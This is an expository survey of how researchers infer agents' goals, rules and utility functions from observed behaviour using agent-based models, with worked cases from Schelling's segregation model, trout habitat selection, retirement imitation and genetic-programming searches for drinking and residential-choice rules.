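# Recovering unknown goals and utility functions from observed behaviour with agent-based models

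## What it means to recover a goal from behaviour

An agent-based model simulates many individual agents that follow rules and interact, producing larger patterns. Researchers have built such models of epidemics, markets, flocks of birds and the growth of cities. They usually write the rules themselves and run the simulation to see what patterns result. Researchers can also use these models to explain a pattern they have already observed. They propose rules or goals for the agents, simulate each proposal, and keep those whose output resembles the observations. The aim is to infer what people or animals were trying to do from evidence of their behaviour.

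This is harder than it sounds, and one of the earliest agent-based models already shows why.

### Schelling's checkerboard

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1971) explored how much residential segregation could arise from individual choices alone. He scattered 138 counters of two colours at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving about a third of the squares empty. Each counter stands for a household, and its neighbourhood is the eight squares around it. Every household wants at least half of its neighbours to share its colour, and moves to the nearest empty square that meets this demand if its current one doesn't. Each move changes the neighbourhoods the household leaves and joins, so some contented households become discontented and move in turn, until no household wants to move. Schelling did this by hand, and suggested that readers try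 it with a roll of pennies and a roll of nickels.

At the start, 43 households were discontented, and the average household had about equal numbers of neighbours of each colour. At the end, between four-fifths and five-sixths of the average household's neighbours shared its colour, and the number of households with no neighbours of the other colour had risen from 13 to 54. Moving the households in a different order produced an even more lopsided board. No household's preferences required this much separation, since an alternating pattern, like the squares of a chessboard, would have satisfied everyone.

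When Schelling lowered the demand for like neighbours to about one-third, segregation was slight, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for each unlike one, against more than four when the demand was one-half. Yet Epstein (2023), in *Inverse Generative Social Science*, states that segregation results even when agents want as few as one in four neighbours of their own colour. The result probably depends on whether satisfied households can move. Hatna and Benenson (2014), in *Combining segregation and integration*, ran a computer version in which each household looks at the 24 cells around it. When satisfied households never move, a random board stays mixed for any demand up to 7/24. The board segregates at any demand from 5/24 upwards when a satisfied household has a 1 per cent chance at each step of trying to move to another place that suits it equally well.

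A population whose households want a quarter of their neighbours (6 of 24) to be like them ends up mixed in one version of the model and segregated in the other. The households have the same goal in both versions and differ only in how restless they are.

### Rules, utility functions and policies

What agents want and what they do therefore need separate names. An *agent rule* is the instruction that turns what an agent perceives into what it does. A *utility function* is a numerical ranking of outcomes that an agent is assumed to try to make as high as possible. In Schelling's original description the two are fused, since "wants half" and "moves if it has less than half" come to nearly the same thing. Hatna and Benenson pull them apart. If *f* is the share of like neighbours at a location and *F* is the share the household requires, the utility of the location is

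*u* = min(*f*, *F*) / *F*.

A household that requires a quarter and has an eighth gets a utility of 0.5; with a quarter or more, it gets 1. The moving rule is a separate part of the program. A dissatisfied household inspects 30 random empty cells and moves to the best one if it is an improvement.

Many methods for inferring goals use a more general framework, the *Markov decision process*. It has four parts: the situations an agent can be in, the actions open to it, the probability of each next situation given the present one and the action taken, and a *reward function* that gives each action in each situation a numerical score. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present situation and action. The reward function is the step-by-step form of a utility function, and the agent aims to maximize its total reward over time. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in every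 situation, or how likely it is to take each action.

A woman decides each morning whether to take an umbrella. She faces two situations, a cloudy sky and a clear one. It rains on 60 per cent of cloudy mornings and 5 per cent of clear ones. Suppose that carrying the umbrella causes her 1 unit of annoyance and a soaking causes her 5. Going without it causes an average of 0.6 × 5 = 3 units on a cloudy morning and 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 on a clear one, so her best policy is to carry the umbrella exactly when it is cloudy. "If cloudy, take the umbrella" is also an agent rule, and she could follow it out of habit, or because her mother told her to, without weighing the consequences.

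### The inverse problem, and when it has an answer

The *forward problem* is to work out what behaviour a set of rules produces. Epstein (1999) describes doing this by placing a population of varied agents in a suitable environment and letting them interact by simple local rules to generate the large-scale regularity. The *inverse problem* is to infer the rules or goals that produced an observed behaviour. A forward run always produces some result, but the inverse problem may have one answer, a great many, or none among the candidates considered.

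Statisticians and econometricians define precisely when data can determine an unknown. Let θ be the unknown (a rule, a weight or a whole utility function) and let *P*θ be the probability distribution of the data an observer would see if θ were the truth. *A general theory of identification* (Bojinov, 2020) gives the standard definition, which is roughly that θ is identifiable if the mapping from θ to *P*θ is one-to-one, so different values of θ always imply different distributions. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) call two candidates that imply the same distribution "observationally equivalent". No statistical method can distinguish such a pair, however large the sample, because every possible data set is equally probable under both.

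In the umbrella example, suppose an observer knows the chances of rain and knows that carrying the umbrella lowers the woman's utility by 1. The observer assumes she always makes the best choice and wants to find *c*, the utility she loses if she gets soaked. The woman takes the umbrella on cloudy mornings, so 0.6*c* must be more than 1. She leaves it on clear ones, so 0.05*c* must be less than 1. Any *c* between about 1.7 and 20 produces the same behaviour, so observing more mornings with the same chances of rain would not narrow the range.

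Dufour and Hsiao add that a feature of θ is still identifiable if it is the same in all the observationally equivalent candidates. Here, every candidate implies that she would rather carry an umbrella than be soaked, so the data identify that part of her utility function.

Identifiability also depends on the type of data. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of how econometricians use the concept, asks whether an unlimited amount of the available type of data would determine θ. If the woman moves to a town where rain follows 15 per cent of clear mornings, she will start carrying the umbrella on clear days only if *c* is above about 6.7. Observing her new policy once would therefore narrow the range of possible values of *c* further than any number of observations of her old policy could.

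Lewbel also insists that identification always requires a model, meaning assumptions about how the data were generated. The umbrella calculation assumed that the woman knows the true odds of rain. If she overestimates them, the calculation is wrong. In an early example of a mistaken assumption in economics, Philip Wright pointed out in 1915 that what looked like an upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve. Demand had been shifting, so the prices and quantities showed how sellers behaved rather than what buyers wanted.

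### Aggregate patterns and individual records

This work uses two broad kinds of data. *Aggregate patterns* describe a population, such as a map of who lives where, a yearly total, or the shape of a flock. They are usually the *target pattern*, the observed data that an agent-based simulation is meant to reproduce. *Individual action sequences* record each action a particular agent took and the situation it was in.

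Aggregate data are often all that is available, but they leave out a lot of information. In Hatna and Benenson's simulations, where satisfied households occasionally move, a population takes about 10,000 time steps to segregate if households require 5/24 of their neighbours to be like them, and no more than 15 if they require half or more. The speed of segregation is a strong clue to the share of like neighbours that households require, but a single map of the settled pattern does not show it.

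A sequence of individual actions is much closer to what we want to recover, because a policy specifies how an agent acts in different situations. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys methods that use an agent's recorded history to predict its actions, goals or beliefs. In its notation, *P*(*a* | *H*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* after history *H*. Given enough data, one can estimate these probabilities directly for histories that recur. But the record has to contain what the agent was responding to. For example, a record of when people carry umbrellas would be of little use without the weather. Many methods assume that the relevant factors are known in advance, and Albrecht and Stone warn that predictions can be very unreliable when the factors are unknown and the method cannot reconstruct them from the history.

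### Pattern, rule, utility function

Success at the inverse problem can mean reproducing a pattern, recovering the rule that produced it, or recovering the utility function behind the rule. Schelling's checkerboard model is enough to show how much these differ.

Reproducing the observed pattern is the easiest, but it shows only that a goal could have produced the pattern, not that it did. For example, a simulation in which every household demands that at least half its neighbours be like itself yields a segregated board, so that demand could have produced a segregated city. Epstein holds that nobody has explained a social pattern without growing it from plausible agents, but he is emphatic that growing it is not enough, because a model might grow the right pattern in a patently absurd way. Segregation also has other serious candidate causes. Schelling deliberately left organised discrimination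 and the sorting of rich from poor out of his model, and allowed that individual choice might deserve only third place among the causes. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page in an online research notebook, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" how racial segregation actually arose in America.

Even if individual choice alone produced a segregated pattern, the rule behind those choices is still unsettled. Schelling printed one more segregated board and invited readers to guess what demands had generated it. Just over three-quarters of neighbours on that board were alike, and 38 per cent of households had no neighbour of the other colour, almost the same as the 39 per cent on one of the boards where everyone had demanded half. No household had demanded any ratio, though a reader would naturally guess one slightly under half. Each wanted three neighbours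 of its own colour among the eight surrounding squares and treated a neighbour of the other colour just like an empty square. The two maps look alike, but a promise that no group will be outnumbered would matter a great deal to the households that demanded half, which were avoiding minority status, and not at all to those that only wanted company of their own colour.

An observer can use the map to rule out some preferences, but not to identify a single rule among those that remain. When Schelling gave households an upper limit as well as a lower one, so that they wanted some neighbours of the other colour, the boards looked visibly different. The minority could end up strung out in lines, and the empty squares gathered in clusters. An observer who saw an ordinary segregated board could therefore rule that preference out.

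Now suppose the observer has watched every move and established beyond doubt that households leave when fewer than half their neighbours are of their own colour, go to the nearest acceptable square, and otherwise stay put. The households may care only about not being outnumbered. They may also mildly enjoy each additional neighbour of their own colour, or mildly enjoy neighbours of the other colour as long as they are not outnumbered. If the trouble of moving even one square outweighs these mild pleasures, and being outnumbered is bad enough to justify any trip, then all three kinds of household make the same moves, except when they choose between two squares at equal distance. The observer can therefore know the rule completely without knowing whether these households would like their neighbourhood to be more mixed or less.

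The difference appears when circumstances change. If moving becomes cheap, households that like their own colour will drift towards the middle of their cluster, while those that like variety will drift towards its edge. This is the main reason to recover the utility function as well as the rule. A rule describes what agents do under the observed conditions, but a utility function, if one exists and has been correctly identified, also predicts what they will do under new conditions.

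### Where the idea came from

Schelling raised the inverse question when he introduced his segregation model. In the abstract of *Models of Segregation* (1969), a RAND Corporation memorandum, he set out to clarify how far one can infer individual preferences from collective segregation. In the abstract of his 1971 article, he concluded that one usually can't.

Joshua Epstein proposed automating the search two decades later, in a September 1992 memo titled "Using Genetic Algorithms to Grow Artificial Societies", which he sent to Ed Knapp, then president of the Santa Fe Institute. A genetic algorithm scores a set of candidate solutions, discards the poor ones, and makes new candidates by altering and recombining the rest. A memo from August had proposed growing whole artificial societies from rules that a researcher writes. The September memo sketched the reverse process, which starts from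 the society and uses the algorithm to find the agents. Epstein attached both memos to the 2023 essay, which sets out the method in full and introduces several applications, including an evolved variant of Schelling's model.

Computer scientists came to a similar problem by studying individual agents. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program is given a reward function and has to find a good policy. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the reverse task, now known as *inverse reinforcement learning*. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Part of the motivation was scientific, since researchers cannot directly observe the reward function of a bee or a person.

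Epstein's program looks for rules and does not require that they serve any goal; the 2023 essay argues largely against treating people as maximisers of utility. Inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, assumes that there is a reward function to find, a premise that economists had already examined for consumers in revealed preference theory. Even if such a function exists, it may not be the only one that explains the behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) presents the first algorithms for the task, but before deriving them it characterises the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

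## Testing a few hand-written goals against observed patterns

The simplest way to infer a goal from behaviour is to write down a few goals the agents might have and test each one in a simulation, without a search algorithm. The researcher builds one simulation of the agents' world, with its terrain, food, dangers and other agents, then lists patterns observed in the real system and decides in advance what will count as reproducing each one. The researcher runs the simulation with each goal in turn and changes nothing else, so any systematic difference in the output must come from the goal. Any goal whose agents fail to reproduce the patterns is rejected.

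### Several weak patterns instead of one strong one

Many ecologists test a model against a range of different patterns, each of which may be quite loose, rather than looking for the goal that best fits the most detailed data available. They call this *pattern-oriented modelling*, a name that appears in the title of a 1996 paper by Volker Grimm and colleagues.

"Trout use faster water in warmer seasons" is a weak pattern because it gives a direction but no quantity, so many wrong goals would match it by luck. But if a wrong goal has an even chance of matching each of six such patterns, and the tests are independent, its chance of matching all six is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. Together, the six are stricter than a single demanding pattern that only one wrong goal in 20 could match, which would let through about three times as many.

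The patterns' independence matters because six patterns that all follow from the same mechanism provide little more evidence than one. Patterns from different circumstances are also harder to match by tuning. A modeller can often adjust the numbers in a simulation until it fits one detailed data set, but an adjustment that improves the fit to one of six patterns may well worsen the fit to another.

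### Three goals for a trout

Railsback and Harvey (2002), in *Analysis of Habitat-Selection Rules Using an Individual-Based Model*, used this approach to ask what a trout is trying to achieve when it chooses where to feed. ("Individual-based model" is the ecologists' name for an agent-based model.) They simulated the cutthroat trout in 184 metres of Little Jones Creek in northern California, dividing it into rectangular cells, each with its own depth, current, food and cover. Every simulated day, each fish moves to the best cell within 200 body lengths. Faster water carries more food past a fish but takes more energy to swim in. Deep water protects larger trout from birds and other land animals, while very shallow water protects the smallest trout from bigger fish. Within a cell, larger fish eat first.

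The three goals differ in what makes a cell "best". Some simulated trout maximized their current daily growth. Others maximized their current chance of surviving the day, counting every danger except starvation. The third goal was *expected maturity*, which is a product of three factors:

EM = *S*risks × *S*starvation × *M*.

*S*risks is the probability of surviving predators and other dangers for the next 90 days, and *S*starvation is the probability of not starving in that time. *M* is the fraction of reproductive size, set at 15 centimetres, that the fish will have reached by the end of the 90 days. The fish assumes that today's conditions will last, so if its daily chance of surviving predators and other dangers is *s*, then *S*risks is *s*⁹⁰.

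Small differences in daily survival matter because they compound. In one run, the growth-maximizing trout preferred a fairly fast, shallow cell with a daily survival probability of 0.9962, while the trout maximizing expected maturity preferred a deeper cell with a probability of 0.9999. Over 90 days, the chance of survival is 71 per cent in the first cell and 99 per cent in the second. The deeper cell also had enough food to prevent starvation.

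Railsback and Harvey took six patterns from the literature on real stream fish and recreated the circumstances of each.

| Pattern in real fish | Growth | Survival | Expected maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest fish holds the best feeding place, and the next largest takes over when it goes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fish move to the stream's edge during a flood and return afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
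| Young trout use faster water when a larger species competes with them | Yes | No | Yes |
| Young trout use shallower, faster water when predatory fish are about | No | Yes | Partly |
| Adults use faster water in warmer seasons | No | No | Yes |
| Adults accept more danger to get food when food becomes scarce | No | No | Yes |

The flood pattern does not distinguish between the three goals, because a current of more than two metres a second is both dangerous and impossible to feed in. The feeding hierarchy counts against only the survival goal and the response to predators counts against only the growth goal, so both patterns are needed to narrow the three goals to one.

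The last two patterns are the most informative, because we can see exactly why both rivals fail. In the scarcity test, Railsback and Harvey put five adult trout in a pool and, after five days, cut the food supply by two-thirds. The cut didn't change which cell offered the most growth or which was safest, so the growth-maximizing and survival-maximizing trout stayed where they were. Of the trout maximizing expected maturity, the four largest moved at once to a cell with the most food and twice the daily risk of death. They ate everything there, so the smallest trout had to feed elsewhere, and it moved to an even more dangerous cell as its reserves ran down.

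Temperature works the same way. Warm water raises a trout's energy needs everywhere in the stream, so it hardly changes how the cells rank for growth or safety. The growth-maximizing trout used currents averaging 45 to 46 centimetres a second in every season, and the survival-maximizing trout used currents averaging 25. For trout maximizing expected maturity, the average rose from 25 at 5°C to 31 at 20°C, because a fish that burns more energy is at greater risk of starving.

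This reasoning also disposes of a goal that Railsback and Harvey never simulated. Some ecologists had proposed that animals minimize the ratio of mortality risk to growth. If growth falls by the same proportion everywhere, the cell with the lowest ratio stays the same, so this rule could not explain the shift either. (It also gives nonsensical answers wherever a fish would lose weight.)

Separate runs of 75 simulated days give an evolutionary reason to favour expected maturity. Among the youngest trout, 55 per cent of those pursuing expected maturity survived, compared with 38 per cent of those maximizing growth. Only 17 per cent of those maximizing survival survived, because so many starved while avoiding other dangers.

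### How much the trout results establish

Expected maturity is usually credited with reproducing all six patterns, but that is generous for the predator response. Real young trout respond to predators by moving to water that is both shallower and faster. The simulated trout moved from an average depth of 35 centimetres to 27, but the current they used barely changed, from 20.5 to 21 centimetres a second. Railsback and Harvey attribute this to the simulated stream, which had slow shallows that the channel in one of the original experiments mostly lacked. They may be right, but the survival goal did better on this pattern, with depth falling from 43 centimetres to 16 and current rising from 13 centimetres a second to 17.

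A simulation can also fail to reproduce a pattern because of how it models the environment, so a failure rejects only the combination of the goal and the assumptions about the environment. The survival-maximizing trout formed no feeding hierarchy because they all crowded into the safest cell, and in the model a fish's safety did not depend on how many others sheltered there. If good hiding places had run out as food does, these trout might have formed a hierarchy too.

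A more serious limit is that the two patterns reproduced only by expected maturity both concern adult trout. Once a fish passes 15 centimetres, *M* no longer affects its choices, and the fish in the seasonal test averaged about 17 centimetres at the start. A fish longer than 15 centimetres would behave identically if its goal were simply to survive the next 90 days, with starvation counted among the dangers. Railsback and Harvey did not test that goal. The survival goal they did test covers only the current day and ignores starvation. The two patterns are therefore good evidence that trout act as if they look ahead, but much weaker evidence that they care about reaching maturity.

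The results also don't single out 90 days as the right horizon. With a 10-day horizon, a trout would rarely starve before the horizon ended, and expected maturity would give nearly the same choices as the survival goal. Railsback and Harvey found that extending the horizon beyond 90 days made little further difference to which cells scored well.

Later studies by the team added more patterns. In *Population-level analysis and validation of an individual-based cutthroat trout model*, Railsback, Harvey and colleagues (2002) reproduced five population-level patterns, such as the loss of large trout when a stream loses its pools. In *Tests of a theory for diel activity and habitat selection*, Railsback, Harvey and colleagues (2005) gave the fish a similar goal and let them choose when to feed as well as where. The simulation reproduced eight patterns of day and night feeding. For example, trout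 fed relatively more at night in cold water, when they needed less food, and more often by day when food was scarce. A rival goal now has many more patterns to match, and someone would have to simulate it to see whether it could.

### Why a map of the fish is not enough

Many models used in wildlife management are based on the assumption that animals go where conditions suit them best. If this is true, an observer could learn what animals value by mapping where they are, without running simulations. The assumption is very difficult to check in the field because nobody has an independent measure of how good each place is for the animal.

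In a simulated stream, the modellers know the goal because they wrote it themselves. This makes a *known-truth test* possible, in which they generate data from a known goal and see whether a method can recover it. Railsback, Stauffer and Harvey tried this with their virtual trout in 2003. *Individual-based Modeling for Salmonid Management*, a set of slides by their collaborator Lamberson, describes the experiment. For each cell in the stream, the researchers calculated the fitness a trout would have there without competitors. They then recorded where the fish were at one moment and tested how well fish density predicted this fitness, treating three age groups separately.

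Lamberson concludes in a slide that habitat selection does not reveal much about habitat quality. Crowded cells were usually fairly good, but many excellent cells were empty, and density did not predict quality.

Competition was one reason, since large trout kept small ones out of the cells that would have suited them best. Some good cells were empty because there were too few large trout to fill them, or because no fish was close enough to know about them. Other cells were crowded despite being mediocre. In fast water with plenty of food, each fish catches less than it would like and leaves more for others, so the cell can hold many fish that all do rather badly. A cell with abundant food and many predators can also hold many fish.

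The map was a poor guide to what the trout valued, even though they pursued their goal consistently among the cells they knew about. An observer has to model the competition as well as the preferences, as the simulations of rival goals do. Lamberson allows that models based on observed habitat use can make useful short-term predictions when changes to the habitat are small and the species or age group being studied is dominant.

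### Retirement by imitation

Social scientists have tested hand-written goals in a similar way, usually against fewer patterns. In 1961 the US Congress lowered the minimum age for claiming Social Security benefits from 65 to 62. If every worker had been fully informed and had wanted to retire as early as possible, the most common retirement age would have fallen at once, but it took nearly three decades to fall.

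Axtell and Epstein (1999), in *Coordination in Transient Social Networks*, suggested that most people were copying those around them when deciding when to retire. They simulated 8,100 people aged 20 to 100, of three types. "Rational" agents retire as soon as the law allows. "Random" agents, once eligible, have a 50 per cent chance of retiring in each period. Imitators each have 10 to 25 acquaintances, all within five years of their own age, and retire when at least half of those eligible have retired.

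Axtell and Epstein derive the imitators' rule from a utility function. Suppose an imitator gains *w* from each acquaintance who is working while the imitator works, gains *r* from each who is retired while the imitator is retired, and gains nothing from a mismatch. If a fraction *f* of the acquaintances have retired, retiring is worth *rf* and working is worth *w*(1 − *f*), in each case averaged over the circle. Retiring is at least as good when

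*f* ≥ *w* / (*w* + *r*).

A threshold of one-half therefore means that *w* and *r* are equal. If company at work were worth twice as much as company in retirement, the threshold would be two-thirds.

The standard version of the model has 10 per cent rational agents, 85 per cent imitators and 5 per cent random ones. These shares are a starting point for experiments, not an estimate from data. Axtell and Epstein lowered the eligibility age from 65 to 62 and varied the number of rational agents. When between 1 and 4 per cent of the population was rational, the new norm took about 35 periods to become established, which is close to the historical delay. They describe the match as qualitative.

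The delay is evidence against one candidate, a population in which everybody responds to the new law immediately, but it is much weaker evidence for imitation. The model has to match essentially one number, the length of the delay, and several of its settings change that number. Larger circles of acquaintances lengthen the delay, and greater variety in the imitators' thresholds shortens it. A population with more rational agents and larger circles might well take the same 35 periods.

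Other economists had already tried to explain the retirement data with a single representative worker who solves a lifetime optimization problem. Axtell and Epstein object mainly that people are bad at such problems. The objection is reasonable, but it rests on laboratory experiments, not on the retirement data.

An observer can learn even less from the model's final state than from the delay. Any share of rational agents above a small minimum eventually leads to the same norm, with nearly everyone retiring at the earliest age. Although the settled population behaves "as if" everyone were rational, its behaviour fits the assumption that nobody is rational equally well. When several candidates generate the same pattern, *Inverse Generative Social Science* recommends collecting new data on individuals or designing new experiments to decide between them. Here, an obvious first step would be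 to check whether people of the same age, health and savings retire sooner when their friends have retired.

### Theories of cooperation in an irrigation game

Laboratory experiments supply individual data of this sort. In one series, groups of five people managed a simulated irrigation system for ten rounds and earned money based on their performance. In each round, they chose how much to invest in the shared infrastructure and how much water to extract. Players upstream had better access to the water, but the system needed everyone's contributions to keep running. Some groups could communicate fully and others only to a limited extent, and limited communication led to more inequality.

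Janssen and Baggio (2017), in *Using Agent-Based Models to Compare Behavioral Theories on Experimental Data*, compared several theories of the players' behaviour on data from 44 groups. They particularly wanted to explain the effect of communication. The model's entry in the Computational Model Library, an online archive of simulation code, lists three simple baselines, in which players are selfish, cooperative or random, and two more developed theories. These are conditional cooperation, in which people contribute if others do, and social values, in which people care to some degree about what others receive. Janssen and Baggio found that no theory clearly outperformed the others.

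An earlier comparison by the same researchers, on 80 people in 16 groups, had a similar result. According to the Computational Model Library's *Comparing agent-based models on experimental data of irrigation games*, a very simple mixture of random, selfish and altruistic players did not do much worse than the best models. A good fit can mislead, because a mixture with the right proportions can come close to a group's average behaviour even if no actual player is purely selfish, purely altruistic or random.

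Theories can tie like this because their predictions are too similar for the data to separate, or because they are all wrong to about the same degree. In this case the list of theories was at least part of the problem, because an automated search later found many rules that fitted the experimental data better than the hand-written ones.

### Letting a classifier choose

In all these studies the researchers had to decide which patterns mattered and how close a match was close enough. Carrella, Bailey and Madsen (2018), in *Indirect inference through prediction*, propose leaving much of that to a statistical procedure. They run each candidate model many times and record a long list of summary statistics from every run. They then train a classifier, a program that uses only these statistics to identify which model produced them. They give it the same statistics from the real data and see which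 model it identifies. In one example, a fishery simulation, the candidates are heuristics, or rules of thumb.

The classifier that Carrella and colleagues use gives a weight to each statistic and drops those that don't help to tell the candidates apart. In the trout example, it would give little weight to the response to floods, because all three goals reproduce it. The modeller still has to supply the statistics, but no longer has to rank them by judgement. If a candidate has unknown numerical settings, Carrella and colleagues advise estimating them on separate data, so that the same observations are not used both to tune a model and to select it.

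The procedure cannot compensate for a poor list of candidates. A standard classifier divides a total probability of 1 among the models it was trained on, with no option for "none of these". Suppose the list for a fishery contains one rule of thumb and one perfect profit-maximizer, and the classifier gives the rule of thumb 95 per cent. The catch data then look much more like the rule's output than the maximizer's, which is a good reason to doubt that the fishers are perfect maximizers, provided the simulated fishery is realistic. But the fishers could be following a third rule that nobody wrote down, and that possibility does not lower the 95 per cent. Modellers can at least check whether the real statistics fall within the range that the winning model produces. If they fall well outside it, every candidate on the list may be wrong.

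## Evolving agent rules from building blocks

A hand-written list of candidate rules contains only those that somebody thought of. Epstein proposes instead that researchers write down the parts of rules and have a program assemble and test them. This method, *inverse generative social science*, is the one sketched in the September 1992 memo. The program can try tens of thousands of rules, including some that no person would have written, but it builds them all from parts the researcher supplied.

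### Six decisions before the search

*Inverse Generative Social Science* lists six things that a researcher has to specify. *Toward inverse generative social science using multi-objective genetic programming* (Vu, Probst and colleagues, 2019), a study of American drinking habits, illustrates them. The researchers started with a simulation based on the theory of social norms and looked for better formulas for a person's disposition to drink.

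1. Vu and colleagues took their target pattern from a national survey that records what share of people drink, how often they drink and how much, for men and women separately.
2. The *primitives* are the building blocks. There were four, each a number from 0 to 1: *payoff*, the pleasure a person gets from drinking; *autonomy*, the person's disregard for social norms; the *injunctive norm*, how acceptable the person thinks drinking is; and the *descriptive norm*, how common the person thinks it is.
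3. The permitted combinations say how primitives may be joined. A formula could add, subtract, multiply or average two quantities, take a square root, or subtract a quantity from 1.
4. The fitness measure scores each rule. Vu and colleagues used two scores, the rule's error and its size.
5. The evolutionary algorithm makes new rules out of old ones. Theirs was genetic programming, with 450 rules in each generation.
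6. The stopping rule ends the search, in this case after 50 generations. Epstein warns that one can rarely be sure that the program has found the best rule by then.

The error score compares each simulated figure *y*\* with the survey's figure *y*. It is the average of

|*y*\* − *y*| / √(*s*² + *d*²),

where *s* is the sampling error of the survey and *d*² is an allowance for the fact that no model is perfect. An error of 1 means that the simulation typically misses by about as much as these two sources of uncertainty would lead one to expect.

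### A rule as a tree

Genetic programming is a genetic algorithm whose candidates are formulas or short programs. In its standard form, it stores each candidate as a tree, with primitives at the tips and operations where the branches meet. This is one of the rules that Vu and colleagues' search produced:

```
               ×
             /   \
            +     payoff
          /   \
         ×     payoff
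       /   \
autonomy    payoff
```

Its value is calculated from the bottom up. For a person with a payoff of 0.5 and an autonomy of 0.4, the lowest operation gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Adding the payoff gives 0.7, and multiplying that by the payoff gives a disposition to drink of 0.35.

Two random changes could create this tree. Suppose the population of rules includes (descriptive norm × payoff) + payoff. A *mutation* alters one part of a tree, and here it replaces the descriptive norm with autonomy. *Crossover* swaps branches between two trees. If the whole mutated rule swaps places with the left-hand payoff in the tree payoff × payoff, one child is the tree above and the other is a single node, payoff.

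For a person who puts the descriptive norm at 0.6, the rule gives 0.8 before the mutation, 0.7 after it and 0.35 after the crossover. A small change to a tree can therefore alter behaviour a lot, which makes it hard to improve rules gradually.

The program can determine whether a child rule is better than its parents only by running the whole simulation with it, in this case with 1,000 people for 15 years from 1979, and comparing the output with the survey. Vu and colleagues kept error and size as separate goals instead of adding them together, and finished with the rules for which no other rule was both smaller and more accurate.

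### What the drinking formulas say

The table gives the eight remaining rules in simplified form, with *p* for payoff, *a* for autonomy, *i* for the injunctive norm and *d* for the descriptive norm. Size is the number of nodes in the original tree.

| Disposition to drink | Size | Error during search | Error after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*² (*a* + √(√(√*d* + *i*) + *d*)) | 16 | 0.451 | 0.407 |
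| *p*² (*a* + √(√(*a* + *d*) + *d*)) | 13 | 0.452 | 0.412 |
| *p*² (*a* + √(*a* + *p*)) | 10 | 0.457 | 0.427 |
| *p*² (*a* + 1) | 7 | 0.495 | 0.395 |
| *p* (*d* + √*p*) | 6 | 0.675 | 0.599 |
| *p* √*p* | 4 | 0.783 | 0.630 |
| *p*² | 3 | 0.929 | 0.689 |
| *p* | 1 | 1.243 | 1.118 |

The last two columns differ because they use different values for the simulation's 27 other numerical settings. Adjusting these for every new rule would have taken far too long, so Vu and colleagues adjusted them once for the original hand-written rule and again at the end for the eight finalists. During the search, bigger rules always fitted better. After recalibration, the seven-node rule fitted best, so the added complexity of the three larger rules brought no benefit. Vu and colleagues suspect that the nested square roots were compensating for settings that the search could not adjust.

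Written this way, the four best rules are variations on one formula, *p*² times autonomy plus something, where the "something" can be an elaborate function of social norms or just the number 1 with little effect on the error. Vu and colleagues conclude that the rules need autonomy and descriptive norms to get the error below 0.5, but two of the four rules that do so contain no norm. The injunctive norm appears only in the largest rule, whose error is about 0.01 higher than that of the seven-node rule. Vu and colleagues rightly decline to reject injunctive norms on such a small difference.

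The names of the primitives also don't reliably indicate what they do in an evolved formula. In the original theory, autonomy sets the balance between a person's own pleasure and social pressure, so a very autonomous person in a hard-drinking society might drink less than others do. The formula *p*² (*a* + 1) has no term for social pressure, and autonomy only makes people drink more. Similarly, the simulation sets each person's payoff from how much that person drank at the start, so the rule "disposition = payoff" means that people go on drinking as they did before. That is enough to bring the error close to 1 because the trends are fairly straight, so the rule's fit is hardly evidence that people drink for pleasure.

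In its original form, the largest rule subtracts a quantity from 1 and then subtracts the result from 1, which gives back the original quantity. Deleting both steps would give a 14-node rule with identical behaviour, but the search never found it, even though it rewarded small size. Epstein expects such leftovers and compares them to body parts that evolution has left without a function.

All these errors were measured on the data used in the search. The survey continued until 2016, so Vu and colleagues could have tested the finished rules on the years after the mid-1990s, but they report no such test. In a later study, previewed in *Inverse Generative Social Science*, the team searched for a single rule that would reproduce the drinking of both men and women in New York State over the longer period from 1984 to 2016. The fit improved in sudden jumps at generations 6, 9 and 21, with long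 waits in between.

### A utility function for mixed neighbourhoods

The technique used in the drinking studies to evolve a rule for behaviour can also evolve a utility function, if the researcher fixes how agents act on it. In *Generating Mixed Patterns of Residential Segregation*, Gunaratne, Hatna and colleagues (2023) did this for a version of Schelling's model. Real cities often have segregated and integrated districts side by side, but Schelling's own rule does not produce this mixture. Gunaratne and colleagues searched for a formula that would produce it if households used the formula to rate possible homes.

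The building blocks included Schelling's primitive, *F*Race, which is the share of a location's neighbours who are of the household's own race. The others were the average age of the neighbourhood, its distance from the present home, its isolation, the satisfaction of its residents, and *F*Move, a measure of how much the household has tended to move. Formulas could add, subtract, multiply and divide these quantities. The fitness measure was an index that is high when segregated and integrated areas share the map about equally. Its theoretical maximum is 1/3.

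The winning formula had a mean score of 0.3047, or 91 per cent of the maximum. The runner-up, a long expression with squared terms, scored 0.2260. *F*Race alone, which is Schelling's rule, scored 0.0607 and came eighth among the ten best. The winner was also one of the simplest:

*u* = −*F*Move / *F*Race.

Gunaratne and colleagues describe this as a rapidly diminishing racial bias combined with a tendency to move. The first few neighbours of one's own race increase the utility far more than the last few. If *F*Move is 0.5, raising the share of like neighbours from one in eight to two in eight lifts the utility from −4 to −2, while going from seven in eight to eight in eight lifts it only from −0.57 to −0.5.

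Diminishing bias cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the formula can change behaviour only if *F*Move differs between locations. If *F*Move had the same positive value for every location a household considered, the formula would rank locations in the same order as *F*Race does, and a household that always moved to a better-ranked place would behave as it does under Schelling's rule.

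*Evolutionary Model Discovery* (Gunaratne, 2019), an earlier version of the work, divides the number of homes a household has had by the number of time steps so far. *F*Move equals this fraction for any new location, and 1 minus the fraction for the present home. A household that has had 5 homes in 100 steps has an *F*Move of 0.95 at home and 0.05 elsewhere. For this household, the winning formula gives a home surrounded entirely by like neighbours a utility of −0.95. A new location with one like neighbour in eight has a higher utility, −0.4, so the household leaves. A household that has had 80 homes in 100 steps has an *F*Move of 0.2 at home and 0.8 elsewhere, and it stays unless another location has more than four times its present share of like neighbours.

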